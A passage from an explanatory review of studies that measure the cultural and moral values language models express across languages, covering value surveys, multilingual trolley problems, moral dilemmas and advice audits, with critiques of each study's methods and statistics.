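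That finding partly follows from how correlation works, because noisy answers cannot correlate strongly with anything. In a standard formula from psychological testing, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation between a model's ranking and a country's is 0.8, the human data have a reliability of 0.81 and the model's answers have a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.81 × 0.25) = 0.36. A low correlation may therefore mean that the model's values differ from the country's, or that its answers are too unstable to show any values.

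Research on cultural knowledge also separates language from culture. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions written in 11 language groups and found that models with strong multilingual performance can still have poor knowledge of local culture. *CultureScope* (2025) ran tests on Spanish and Chinese culture and found that longer reasoning did not reliably make up for missing knowledge. Neither study measured values, but a model with limited knowledge of a society has little basis for reproducing its opinions.

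### Variation without national diversity

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered far more languages. They asked GPT-4o-mini 13 survey questions about whether an act is justifiable, using the official wording in every interview language, and repeated each one ten times. For countries with several languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of interviews held in each language. The model's score for Switzerland, for example, gives a weight of about 70% to its answers in German, 25% to those in French and 5% to those in Italian.

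The answers varied substantially with the language, but languages with similar answers did not clearly group by language family. Vicario and colleagues found that the model's answers matched human answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries, whether measured by correlation or by average gap. They also found that Western and non-Western countries were closer together in the model's answers than in the survey, while distances between countries within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

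This method necessarily loses some national diversity because it assigns the same model answers to every country that used the same questionnaire language. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia all receive one set of answers in Arabic, and a dozen Spanish-speaking places in Latin America and the Caribbean receive another in Spanish. Shared languages cannot explain why Western and non-Western countries moved closer together, since most of those pairs do not share a language.

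The results also depended on the subject.

| Subject | Acts | The model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Civic rules | Claiming benefits wrongly, dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Stricter than people in most countries, with almost no variation between countries |
| Personal morality | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to Western opinion in every language, and so further from opinion elsewhere |
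| Public order | Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | More accepting than people outside the West, with mixed results inside it |
| Political violence | A single question | Generally more accepting than people, and more varied between countries |

The gap between Western and non-Western countries narrowed mostly on the five questions about personal morality. According to the paper's results section, the model is more restrictive on these than people outside the West. This is probably an error, because according to the discussion section, the model's answers cluster around the range of Western countries, where people are more accepting. The study tested only one small model, with one wording per language.

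Piper used larger models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2) and found even less variation. The models gave liberal and secular answers in nearly every language to her 15 questions, some taken directly from the World Values Survey and others rewritten as requests for advice. In all six languages, all three models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's and that men make better leaders, statements that many people around the world agree with. The models often declined to say whether people who dress or act as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else. When they did answer, they typically agreed strongly, whereas only 12% of survey respondents do.

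Requests for advice gave similar results. When the user wrote that their son had come out as gay and that they did not "believe in that", ChatGPT recommended acceptance in every language. The clearest exception was a question about joining a protest against new labour laws despite a sister's worries. DeepSeek was reassuring in English but consistently discouraged the user from going when answering in Chinese, while ChatGPT was willing to give advice on protesting in both languages. Piper also noticed that Claude reasoned in English before replying in another language, which could explain some of the uniformity.

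Piper's test has few questions and no country-by-country scores, so it shows the general direction of the models' answers better than it shows which populations they match. She does not think this direction needs correcting, because she believes the models are right about equality between the sexes. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) favours making models less WEIRD, provided they do not come to violate human rights.

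### What "Western" means

Calling models "Western" could mean that they answer like Americans, that they answer like north-west Europeans, or that they are broadly neutral but take progressive positions on a few subjects where Western populations are also progressive.

The evidence that models' answers lean toward American values is mixed. *Multilingual != Multicultural* tested six models. In English, all six gave answers closer to American values than to those of English-speaking countries in general. In Dutch, five were closer to Americans than to Dutch people, and in Danish, three were closer to Americans than to Danes. In Portuguese, none was closer to Americans than to the people of Portugal and Brazil.

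Individual questions show larger departures from American opinion. When Durmus and colleagues asked the Anthropic model to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose the economy. If everyone else chose democracy, the model's similarity score on this question is about 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia. The model's answer is much closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion, but it still describes American opinion poorly. Likewise, about 31% of Americans called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, while the model by default gave that answer a probability of 0.8%.

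The correlation of −0.70 that Atari and colleagues found also does not establish that models answer like Americans in particular. A model that answered like the Dutch or the Swedes would produce a similar figure, because the Netherlands and Sweden are also WEIRD societies. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found a lean toward the United States, but also toward Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. A chart by Yan Tao and colleagues, reproduced by Piper, places ChatGPT models high on both secular and self-expression values but does not show that they match any one country.

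Evidence for a north-west European pattern comes from *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, by Maria-Louisa Wightman, Guillaume Bied and Tijl De Bie of Ghent University. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each and only in English. They compared each model's most frequent answer with the answers of 50,116 individual respondents. On each question, the score is

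1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options.

Swedes had the highest average score and Bulgarians the lowest. Scandinavian and central European countries generally scored high, and some Balkan and Baltic countries scored low. The difference between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09, or about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The survey does not include the United States, so it can't show whether the models are closer to Swedes than to Americans.

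In the same study, the two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 (0.75) and Mistral Large (0.71), both tended to choose the middle of the scale. This can raise a score based on the gap between a model's answers and people's. If people are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5 is 2.7 points from them on average and scores 0.75, while one that always answers 9 is 4.2 points away and scores 0.62. An overall score of 0.75 therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has learned what Europeans value. Wightman and colleagues put little weight on the absolute scores, which changed when they resampled the models' answers, while the differences between countries and groups stayed stable. They also concluded that people's tendency to give extreme answers did not account for the main differences.

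The third pattern, neutrality with progressive answers on selected subjects, best fits most of these results. When asked about sex between unmarried adults, the 2023 Anthropic model assigned a 67.3% probability to "depends on the situation". The models Piper tested typically refused to agree or disagree about abortion or the existence of God in any language, yet took firm positions on gender equality. GPT-4o-mini was close to Western opinion on personal morality, but it was stricter on cheating and bribery than people almost everywhere. This strictness isn't typical of Western opinion. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions about gender equality and gay rights partly explain their result, because most models either refuse those questions or answer in favour of equal rights.

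They also ran a separate analysis that comes close to testing this idea, using only 21 questions about general personal values, such as the importance of being rich, following rules or helping others. For the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, a person's country explained much less of how well the model matched their answers on these questions than on the full set. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main exception. This suggests that for most of these models the differences between countries come largely from practical and political questions. But people's answers to abstract questions may differ less between countries, which would produce the same result whatever the models answered. A more direct test would keep the political questions, drop only those on gender and sexuality, and check whether the ranking of countries holds.

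### Disagreement within a country

Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that averaging answers by country hides differences of opinion within each country. Wightman and colleagues could measure these differences because they scored each model against individuals. Depending on the model, a person's country explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how well the model matched them, so at least 72% of the variation was between people living in the same country.

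The models better matched people with more education, higher incomes or higher-status occupations. People who described their household income as most comfortable scored 0.039 higher than those who described it as least comfortable. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, which is more than half the difference between Sweden and Bulgaria. Less religious people scored higher than more religious people, and women scored slightly higher than men. People living on farms or in the countryside had the best match of any type of residence, which does not fit the picture of an urban elite.

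Countries differ in how educated, wealthy and religious their people are, which might have explained the gaps between them. Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up as the whole sample, but the gaps hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation between countries fell from 0.032 to 0.029. Country and social background each explained some variation that the other did not, and together they explained 28% to 43% of the total, depending on the model. Allowing for interactions between them improved the predictions only moderately, which suggests that the models' answers match the same kinds of people better across most of Europe.

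Disagreement within a country complicates the idea of a model that answers "like a Bulgarian" or "like a Russian". The most common Russian answer about sex between unmarried adults, given by 42.1% of Russians, was that it is morally acceptable. A model that always gave that answer in Russian would still give a different answer from most Russians.

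## Moral dilemmas posed in several languages

In a values survey, a person or a language model can rate both loyalty and honesty as very important, but a dilemma requires a choice between conflicting values. In the paternity-test case that Li and colleagues describe, the model can't side with both the parents and the girlfriend, so its verdict shows which consideration it gives more weight. If researchers also ask for an explanation, they can check whether different verdicts come from different priorities or from different readings of the story.

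*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) describes early studies, including one from 2022 by Hämmerl and colleagues, that tested multilingual models on single actions, such as cheating in a relationship, rather than on moral dilemmas. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a later questionnaire study by Meltem Aksoy, in which the models' profile of moral foundations varied across eight languages.

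### A trolley problem in 107 languages

In the trolley problem, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The Moral Machine, a research website, replaced the train with a self-driving car and collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 language models on text versions of these scenarios, using Google Translate to produce 460 in each of 107 languages.

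In one scenario, a car's brakes fail and it must hit either a boy or an elderly man. The prompt lists the two and ends with "it should save", which the model completes. The researchers run the prompt twice, once with the boy listed first and once with the man first. Suppose the Swahili version has 40 pairs of a younger and an older group, which makes 80 prompts. If the model picks the younger group in 60 of them, its age preference is 60/80 = 0.75. A model that always picks whoever is listed first scores 0.5, because the younger group comes first in half of the prompts.

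The same calculation gives five more scores: for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, fitter people over less fit ones, and people of higher status over those of lower status. Write *h*<sub>i</sub> for people's score on preference *i* and *m*<sub>i</sub> for the model's. The misalignment is the distance between the two sets of scores:

*M* = √( Σ (*h*<sub>i</sub> − *m*<sub>i</sub>)² ).

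The misalignment score runs from 0 to √6 ≈ 2.45. The Moral Machine recorded people's countries but not their languages. For countries with several languages, Jin and colleagues therefore averaged the model's misalignment over those languages, weighted by number of speakers.

Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 series, scored below 0.6 overall. GPT-4o mini did worst, largely because its choices were so one-sided. For example, it always saved humans over pets, whereas some people choose the pets. Jin and colleagues see this as a failure to capture the diversity of human judgment, but having no preferences at all also improves a model's score, as a made-up example shows.

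| Preference | People | Model that picks at random | Model that always sides with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Young over old | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Higher over lower status | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Women over men | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 |
| **Misalignment** | | **0.50** | **0.81** |

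The model that picks at random scores closer to people than the one that always agrees with the majority, even though the random model may not have understood the question.

Jin and colleagues found that, for most models, misalignment in a language was almost unrelated to its number of speakers. They took this as a sign that smaller languages are at no disadvantage, which is one of the study's main conclusions. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score, for example, was 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in both English and Icelandic, and 0.68 in Spanish. But poor comprehension weakens this conclusion. If a model understands Luxembourgish poorly and answers haphazardly, its score on every preference will drift toward 0.5, which may lower its misalignment. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to how much text a model has seen in a language.

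The models' preferences changed with the language. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by Llama 3.1 70B's choices, one group included English, Finnish and Chinese, and another included Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur. These groups don't appear to follow cultural similarities. In the group that included Georgian and Filipino, the model sometimes saved pets over humans, which it never did in the other groups. In the Hungarian and Kazakh group, it chose the fitter person only about half the time. Both results are shifts toward an even split between the two options, so they could just as easily reflect a weaker grasp of these languages as different values.

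Wording also affected the answers. Jin and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of each scenario in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases, compared with the 37.5% expected from coin tosses.

### Choosing whom to save or whom to hit

Vida and colleagues ran a similar experiment in ten languages, using the Moral Machine's own translations. They generated 6,500 scenarios and told each model that it was a self-driving car and had to choose scenario 1 or 2. Native speakers translated this instruction. Five of the twelve models gave too few usable answers, and three chose more or less at random in every language. The other four models' preferences changed with the language, but the changes did not follow the differences between speakers of those languages. The three random models still came closer to the human data than GPT-3.5 or either Llama 3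 model, so the problem in the invented example also occurs in practice.

The two trolley studies have opposite results for Llama 3 70B. Jin and colleagues found that it was one of the three models closest to people's choices, while Vida and colleagues found that it was the furthest from them. In the latter study, it tended to save fewer people over more, pets over humans, people of lower status over those of higher status, and passengers over pedestrians. Most people on the Moral Machine chose the opposite in all four comparisons.

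Vida and colleagues call some of this behaviour immoral, but the models may simply have misread the instructions, a possibility the study did not test. In the study's prompt, choosing a scenario means choosing the outcome in which the car runs over the characters listed there. A model that took the scenario number to mean the group it should save would produce this mirror image of human preferences. That mistake is unlikely with the prompt that Jin and colleagues used, which includes the words "it should save".

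A simple reversal does not explain every result. GPT-3.5 also tended to save fewer people, but it favoured those who obeyed the law, as most people do, and a reversal should have flipped both preferences. Vida and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 tended to save more people in an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, which asked in English which case was "better for autonomous driving". They suspect the difference in instructions is responsible.

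Missing answers make the comparison between languages harder to interpret. The share of sessions with invalid or blocked responses was 38% in Arabic, 30% in Korean and Portuguese, and 1% in English, so a model's preferences in Arabic may be based on a different set of scenarios than its preferences in English. The cultural groups are also crude. The "Eastern" group includes Arabic along with Chinese, Japanese and Korean, while the "Southern" group contains only Spanish.

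### Verdicts and explanations in six languages

Farid and colleagues tested language models on four sets of moral dilemmas that are more varied than trolley problems, which few people will ever face. The dilemmas were in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The current version of their paper covers 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, several of them released in 2026.

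| Dataset | Original language | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| MoralExceptQA | English | Whether it is acceptable to break a rule in 148 unusual situations |
| ETHICS | English | Questions of duty, justice, virtue, well-being and common sense |
| CMoralEval | Chinese | Whether an action is right in a given situation (6,072 cases) |
| UniMoral | All six | Which action to take in a dilemma (194 cases per language) |

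A translation model produced the missing versions of the first three datasets. UniMoral needed no translation because its scenarios and human judgments come from speakers of each language.

On the two English datasets, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish verdicts in 18% of cases, from their Russian verdicts in 20% and from their Chinese verdicts in 21%. Farid and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of ten languages by Nair and colleagues, in which models classified the same situations about helping others differently depending on the language.

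Farid and colleagues compared the verdicts with human judgments using weighted F1, which is 1 when every verdict matches the human one and about 0.5 for random guesses between two equally common answers. Scores were highest in English on both English datasets, reaching 0.93 on the common-sense cases. On the Chinese dataset, the published scores average 0.52 for English, 0.51 for Russian and 0.46 for Chinese, all so close to guessing that their order means little. On UniMoral, the average score fell from 0.75 in English to 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, with the other three languages in between. Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the human judgments can fully explain the English advantage.

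In one of their examples, a person stopped exercising with their trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself, and the model is asked whether this is reasonable. In English and Chinese, it answered yes, because the trainer needs rest. In Arabic, it answered no, because she could no longer train effectively. In Russian, it answered yes, but because the break might show that she is inefficient. The Russian verdict matches the English one, but its explanation is closer to the Arabic one, a difference that comparing verdicts alone would miss. Neither the Arabic nor the Russian explanation expresses a recognisable moral outlook, and both look like misreadings of the story.

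Farid and colleagues then examined the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score, using Llama 3.3 70B to label the ethical theories in them. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their effects on well-being, was the most prominent in five languages, while the Hindi explanations placed more weight on duties and rules. An expert who labelled 40 of the explanations, half in English and half in Hindi, largely agreed with the automatic labels. The researchers conclude that the models' reasoning varies less between languages than their verdicts do. However, the prompts may have caused some of this similarity. Most of the cases come from ETHICS, and several of its prompts name the theory the model should apply. One Hindi prompt describes the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics.

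From 180 explanations, Farid and colleagues developed a classification of errors that they call FAULT.

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Framework misfit | The model applies an ethical theory that doesn't suit the cultural setting |
| Asymmetric judgment | The same case gets different verdicts in different languages |
| Uneven reasoning | Some steps, such as weighing consequences, get more attention in one language than in another |
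| Loss of moral signals | Morally relevant considerations become weaker or disappear in some languages |
| Tilted values | A moral concern affects verdicts differently from one language to another |

Researchers can detect asymmetric judgments just by comparing a model's verdicts across languages. To identify a framework misfit, they must first decide which ethical theory suits speakers of a language such as Hindi, who may well disagree about that among themselves.

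The evidence for tilted values comes from two analyses. In the first, Farid and colleagues scored the wording of each case with a dictionary that links words to moral foundations, then tested whether the scores predicted the verdict across 264,897 decisions. In English, Russian and Chinese, language about care and fairness made the models more likely to call an act permissible, while language about loyalty, authority and sanctity made them less likely to. In Hindi, language about loyalty had a strong effect in the opposite direction. In Spanish, the models were less likely to permit an act when the wording concerned fairness and more likely to when it concerned authority. These differences may partly reflect the translation of the dictionary, which exists only in English. When the researchers translated it back into English, the Arabic version was less similar to the original (0.68, where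 1 means identical) than the Hindi version (0.81).

The other analysis used the human annotators' moral-foundation scores from UniMoral. Care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any language, and no foundation did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. These results don't support the idea that models adopt the values of a language's speakers, but with only 194 cases per language, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

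### Different values or poorer comprehension

Hindi's average score on UniMoral is 0.32, well below the score expected from guessing. The scores of individual models suggest a cause other than values. For values to explain the low average, the models would have to disagree with Hindi speakers most of the time.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
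| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Llama-3.3-70B does about equally well in all six languages, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scores slightly higher in Hindi than in English, so a model trained mostly on English can handle the Hindi dilemmas. Much of the average English advantage comes from models whose scores collapse in certain languages. Moral disagreement is unlikely to produce a score of 0.13, but a model could easily score that low if it picks the same option every time or if the researchers' software can't read its replies. In the example of the overworked trainer, the software couldn't extract a verdict from the Hindi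 reply.

In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024), Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues came closer to separating values from comprehension. They put four dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B in English and six other languages. One was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. They first asked for a verdict on each dilemma 30 times without guidance and took the majority answer as the model's default. Then they added an ethical policy and told the model to follow it strictly.

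The policies come in three levels of detail. In a dilemma about a researcher, the most general policy puts loyalty above impartiality. A more specific one puts loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality, and the most specific names the friend, Aisha, and the norms of scientific publishing. Each policy has a counterpart that ranks the two values in the opposite order, so a model that ignored the policies and always gave the same verdict would be right about half the time.

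GPT-4 followed the policy in 93.3% of cases in English, 88.4% in Spanish, 87.2% in Russian, 79.4% in Arabic, 71.5% in Swahili, 69.9% in Chinese and 62.7% in Hindi. Llama 2 fell from 78.0% in English to 41.2% in Swahili. ChatGPT never exceeded 60%, even in English, so the policies may have had little effect on its answers in any language.

Accuracy alone doesn't show why a model fails, so Agarwal and colleagues calculated two more scores. Bias is how often the model keeps its default verdict when the policy requires the opposite. Confusion is how often it abandons its default verdict when the policy supports that verdict. Two hypothetical models, each given nine policies that oppose its default and nine that support it, illustrate the difference.

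| | Correct when the policy opposes the default | Correct when the policy supports the default | Accuracy | Bias | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn model | 1 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 56% | 0.89 | 0 |
| Muddled model | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 56% | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A model with high bias seems to stick to one position, while a model with high confusion makes mistakes in both directions. GPT-4 scored lowest on both measures, ChatGPT had the highest bias, and Llama 2 had the highest confusion. High confusion is a reasonable sign of poor comprehension. High bias is harder to interpret, because a model that understands the story but not the policy will also fall back on its default position.

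GPT-4's defaults are better evidence of a difference in expressed values. In a dilemma about a man named Rajesh, its verdict in most of the other languages was the opposite of its English one. Its answers were unanimous in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, which random misunderstanding would not produce. The researchers translated the dilemmas by machine and checked the meaning by translating them back, but a mistranslated word could still explain the unanimity. Agarwal and colleagues also found similar bias patterns in English and Spanish, and in Hindi and Chinese, and took this as a hint that more than poor performance was involved. But Hindi and Chinese were also GPT-4's two weakest languages, so shared difficulties could explain their similarity. The paper leaves open whether the biases reflect cultural differences or poor performance.

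Agarwal and colleagues also had no judgments from speakers of the seven languages, so they could not check whether GPT-4 moved closer to those speakers' judgments when its verdict changed with the language. A more direct test would ask the model factual questions about each dilemma in the same language, such as who dies if the car swerves or which value the policy ranks first. Researchers could then keep only the dilemmas the model understood in every language and check whether the remaining differences in its verdicts brought it closer to speakers of each language.

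## Advice and real conversations

People are more likely to ask a chatbot what to do about a quarrel with their parents or a job offer abroad than to ask it to rate abortion from 1 to 10 or choose who dies in a car crash. The advice may not state a moral position, but it can still favour some values over others through what it recommends and what it leaves out.

### Advice for users in different countries

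Kharchenko and colleagues tested five models, all now old, on forced-choice requests for advice, with 50 requests for each of five Hofstede dimensions. The tests covered 36 countries. One version of each prompt was in English and told the model to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from the country. The other was a machine translation into the country's main language and named no country. For three of the dimensions, the table shows the correlation between the countries' Hofstede scores and the share of recommendations at one end of the dimension (such as individualist ones).

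| Model | Individualism: country named | Individualism: translated | Uncertainty avoidance: country named | Uncertainty avoidance: translated | Power distance: country named | Power distance: translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.35 | −0.49 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.27 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| Command R+ | 0.46 | −0.13 | 0.38 | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
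| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.40 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

Every model's advice followed countries' individualism scores to some extent when the prompt named the country, but only the two OpenAI models' advice did so when the prompt's language was the only cue. For power distance, most correlations were negative, so the models tended to recommend deference less often for countries with higher scores.

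The paper marks most of its correlations as statistically significant, including one of −0.03. With 36 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 in either direction to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the tests probably counted many replies for the same country as independent evidence.

Naming the country could also produce a caricature. When asked for an Italian's advice on whether quarrelling children should compete or negotiate over toys, Llama 3 began with "Amico mio!" and stressed the importance of family harmony in Italian culture, in a mixture of Italian and mock-archaic English. The models also usually gave collectivist advice for Japan and individualist advice for the United States, although the two countries have similar individualism scores.

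Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked models for advice instead of giving them a forced choice. He wrote ten dilemmas that end with "What should I do?", about topics such as an arranged marriage, a manager's bad decision or a career abroad while one's parents are ageing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each one for users in ten countries. The prompt was in English or the country's language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India".

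Two other models then scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). To check whether the advice suited each country, Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with a value based on that country's answers to the World Values Survey. The replies were on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey values. The table combines his published scores for each country outside the United States. The gap is the average of the three advice scores minus the survey value.

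| Country | Survey value | Own language, country not named | Own language, country named | English, country named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (English only) | 2.05 | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | 1.9 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | 0.8 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 1.2 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 1.2 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | 0.9 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 0.5 |
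| Germany | 3.51 | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | 0.7 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 0.2 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | −0.4 |

Jeripity Venkata's figures show larger gaps for Russia, China and Brazil than for India, although he reports that the gap was largest for Nigeria and India. He also argues that the negative gap for Japan reveals an outdated stereotype of a group-oriented society. But the advice for Japanese users was about as individualist as the advice for Chinese and Mexican users, and only Japan's survey value stands out. Kharchenko and colleagues give better grounds for suspecting a stereotype, because they found a difference between the advice for Japan and the advice for the United States.

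The survey values are doubtful. The paper uses the same five survey questions as the benchmark for all ten dilemmas, so it judges whether advice about seeing a therapist is too individualist or too collectivist by how religious the country is. China has a value of exactly 1 on deference to authority, which the paper explains as the bottom of the survey's scale. A national average can be that low only if every respondent gave the same extreme answer, so the calculation probably exaggerated the differences between countries. The paper's question numbers also don't appear to match the survey's, and some values may come from questions on other subjects.

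Comparisons within a country don't depend on the survey values. When the prompt was in the country's language, adding a sentence that named the country lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74. Switching to English while keeping that sentence hardly changed the score (3.71). With the country named, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English (*p* = 0.017), Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist (*p* = 0.034), and GPT-5.4's did not differ significantly. The Claude and Gemini differences are not quite significant after a standard correction for testing three models.

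When prompts named no country, those in Hindi produced an average score of 3.15, while no other language fell below 3.90. The lower score may reflect a real adaptation to Indian users. But the models that scored the replies were given each user's country, and they may have rated the same advice as more collectivist when the user was identified as Indian.

The models were most individualist, relative to the survey values, about a woman's career after marriage (1.85 points) and least so about challenging a manager (−0.26). The second result may reflect prudence more than values, because the user says that objecting openly could seriously damage their career. In the therapy dilemma, the user says "I genuinely need help" and a doctor has already recommended treatment, so many people with strong family loyalties would also tell that user to go.

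### Survey answers and advice from the same model

If a model's survey answers predict its advice, researchers can rely on surveys, which are cheaper to run. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested both on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic trains partly on a "constitution" of principles for its behaviour. He chose 55 World Values Survey questions that strongly divide countries and asked each one five times in its original form. He then rewrote each question as a request for advice. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a father whose 19-year-old son has come out. The father's own parents want him to say that it is wrong, while his wife wants to support the son.

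Another instance of the same model read each piece of advice and estimated which answer on the survey's scale it implied. A human coder checked 40 of these estimates and differed from them by less than 0.2 points on average.

Claude's direct answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th (0.77), and Libya came last (0.28). On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, Claude's answer was outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it gave homosexuality a 10, while the most accepting country averaged 9.02.

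Pourdavood describes these as positions that "no human population holds", but this compares one respondent with averages. If 80% of a country's people answer 10 and the rest answer 5, the average is 9, and most people there are more accepting than the average. Claude's answers to single questions are therefore less unusual than they seem. People who choose the most liberal option on so many questions at once may be rarer, but testing that would require individuals' answers.

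The advice leaned in the same general direction. Claude gave a clear recommendation in 30% of the 715 replies. In another 61%, it presented several perspectives but favoured one. It gave the perspectives equal weight in 5% and left the matter to the user's own culture or values in 4%. Clear recommendations made up 80% of the replies on gender and family, compared with 13% of those on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia. Piper found the same contrast in other models.

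When Pourdavood removed the instruction to answer as a survey respondent, Claude refused 44% of the direct questions, up from 15%. It refused none of the requests for advice, and most of its replies to them took a side without being told to. A model that declines to state an opinion may therefore still express one when giving advice, which partly answers the objection by Röttger and colleagues that a forced answer is poor evidence of a model's values.

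It is less clear how closely the advice matches the survey answers. Pourdavood concludes that they show one consistent profile but reports no question-by-question correlation between them. The judging model never placed advice above 9 on a ten-point scale, although Claude's direct answers on homosexuality and sex before marriage were always 10. Either the advice was milder than the survey answers, or the judging model avoided the ends of the scale.

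Pourdavood also added a sentence to the requests saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries. In three quarters of the comparisons with survey data, this did not change the position the judge assigned. When it did, the position moved toward that country's survey average in 60% of cases, only slightly more often than chance would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to respond more to a named country in Jeripity Venkata's audit, but the judges in that audit knew the user's country, and the dilemmas were mostly about family duty, where a model can change its emphasis without giving up a principle. All of Pourdavood's prompts were in English, so he could not test whether changing the language would have had more effect.

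### Chinese and English prompts

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested the effect of language directly, using the concepts of social orientation and cognitive style from cultural psychology. Social orientation is whether people think of themselves mainly as separate individuals (independent) or as members of groups (interdependent). Cognitive style is whether they focus on an object and its category (analytic) or pay more attention to context and relationships (holistic). Psychologists have often found more interdependent and holistic responses in China than in the United States.

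The researchers gave GPT a large set of psychological measures in both languages. Its responses were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese, and more independent and analytic in English. MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu works, reports that ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, shifted in the same way, so the effect is probably not specific to an American developer's training. GPT also recommended advertisements with an interdependent message more often when asked in Chinese.

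Choosing an advertisement is a modest test, but it is closer to real use than a questionnaire. Two companies selling to the same customers could get different campaigns if one asks for marketing advice in Chinese and the other asks in English.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, argue that the results depend on the particular models and tasks, and report that language made little difference when they tested more models and tasks. The advice in Jeripity Venkata's audit fits their view better. Chinese prompts that named no country scored 3.95, not far below the 4.17 for English prompts from the Nigerian part of the test. Naming China lowered the score to 3.50, whether the prompt was in Chinese or in English. These studies' measures are too different to settle the dispute, though, because a model could reason more holistically without recommending greater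 obedience to parents.

### Values in Claude's conversations

Anthropic can study what its models say to actual users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgment and not only facts. Most were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They defined a value as any normative consideration that seemed to guide a reply. If a user complained that their job did not suit them, a suggestion to reshape the role might count as expressing "personal agency", and a suggestion to learn from the experience might count as "professional growth".

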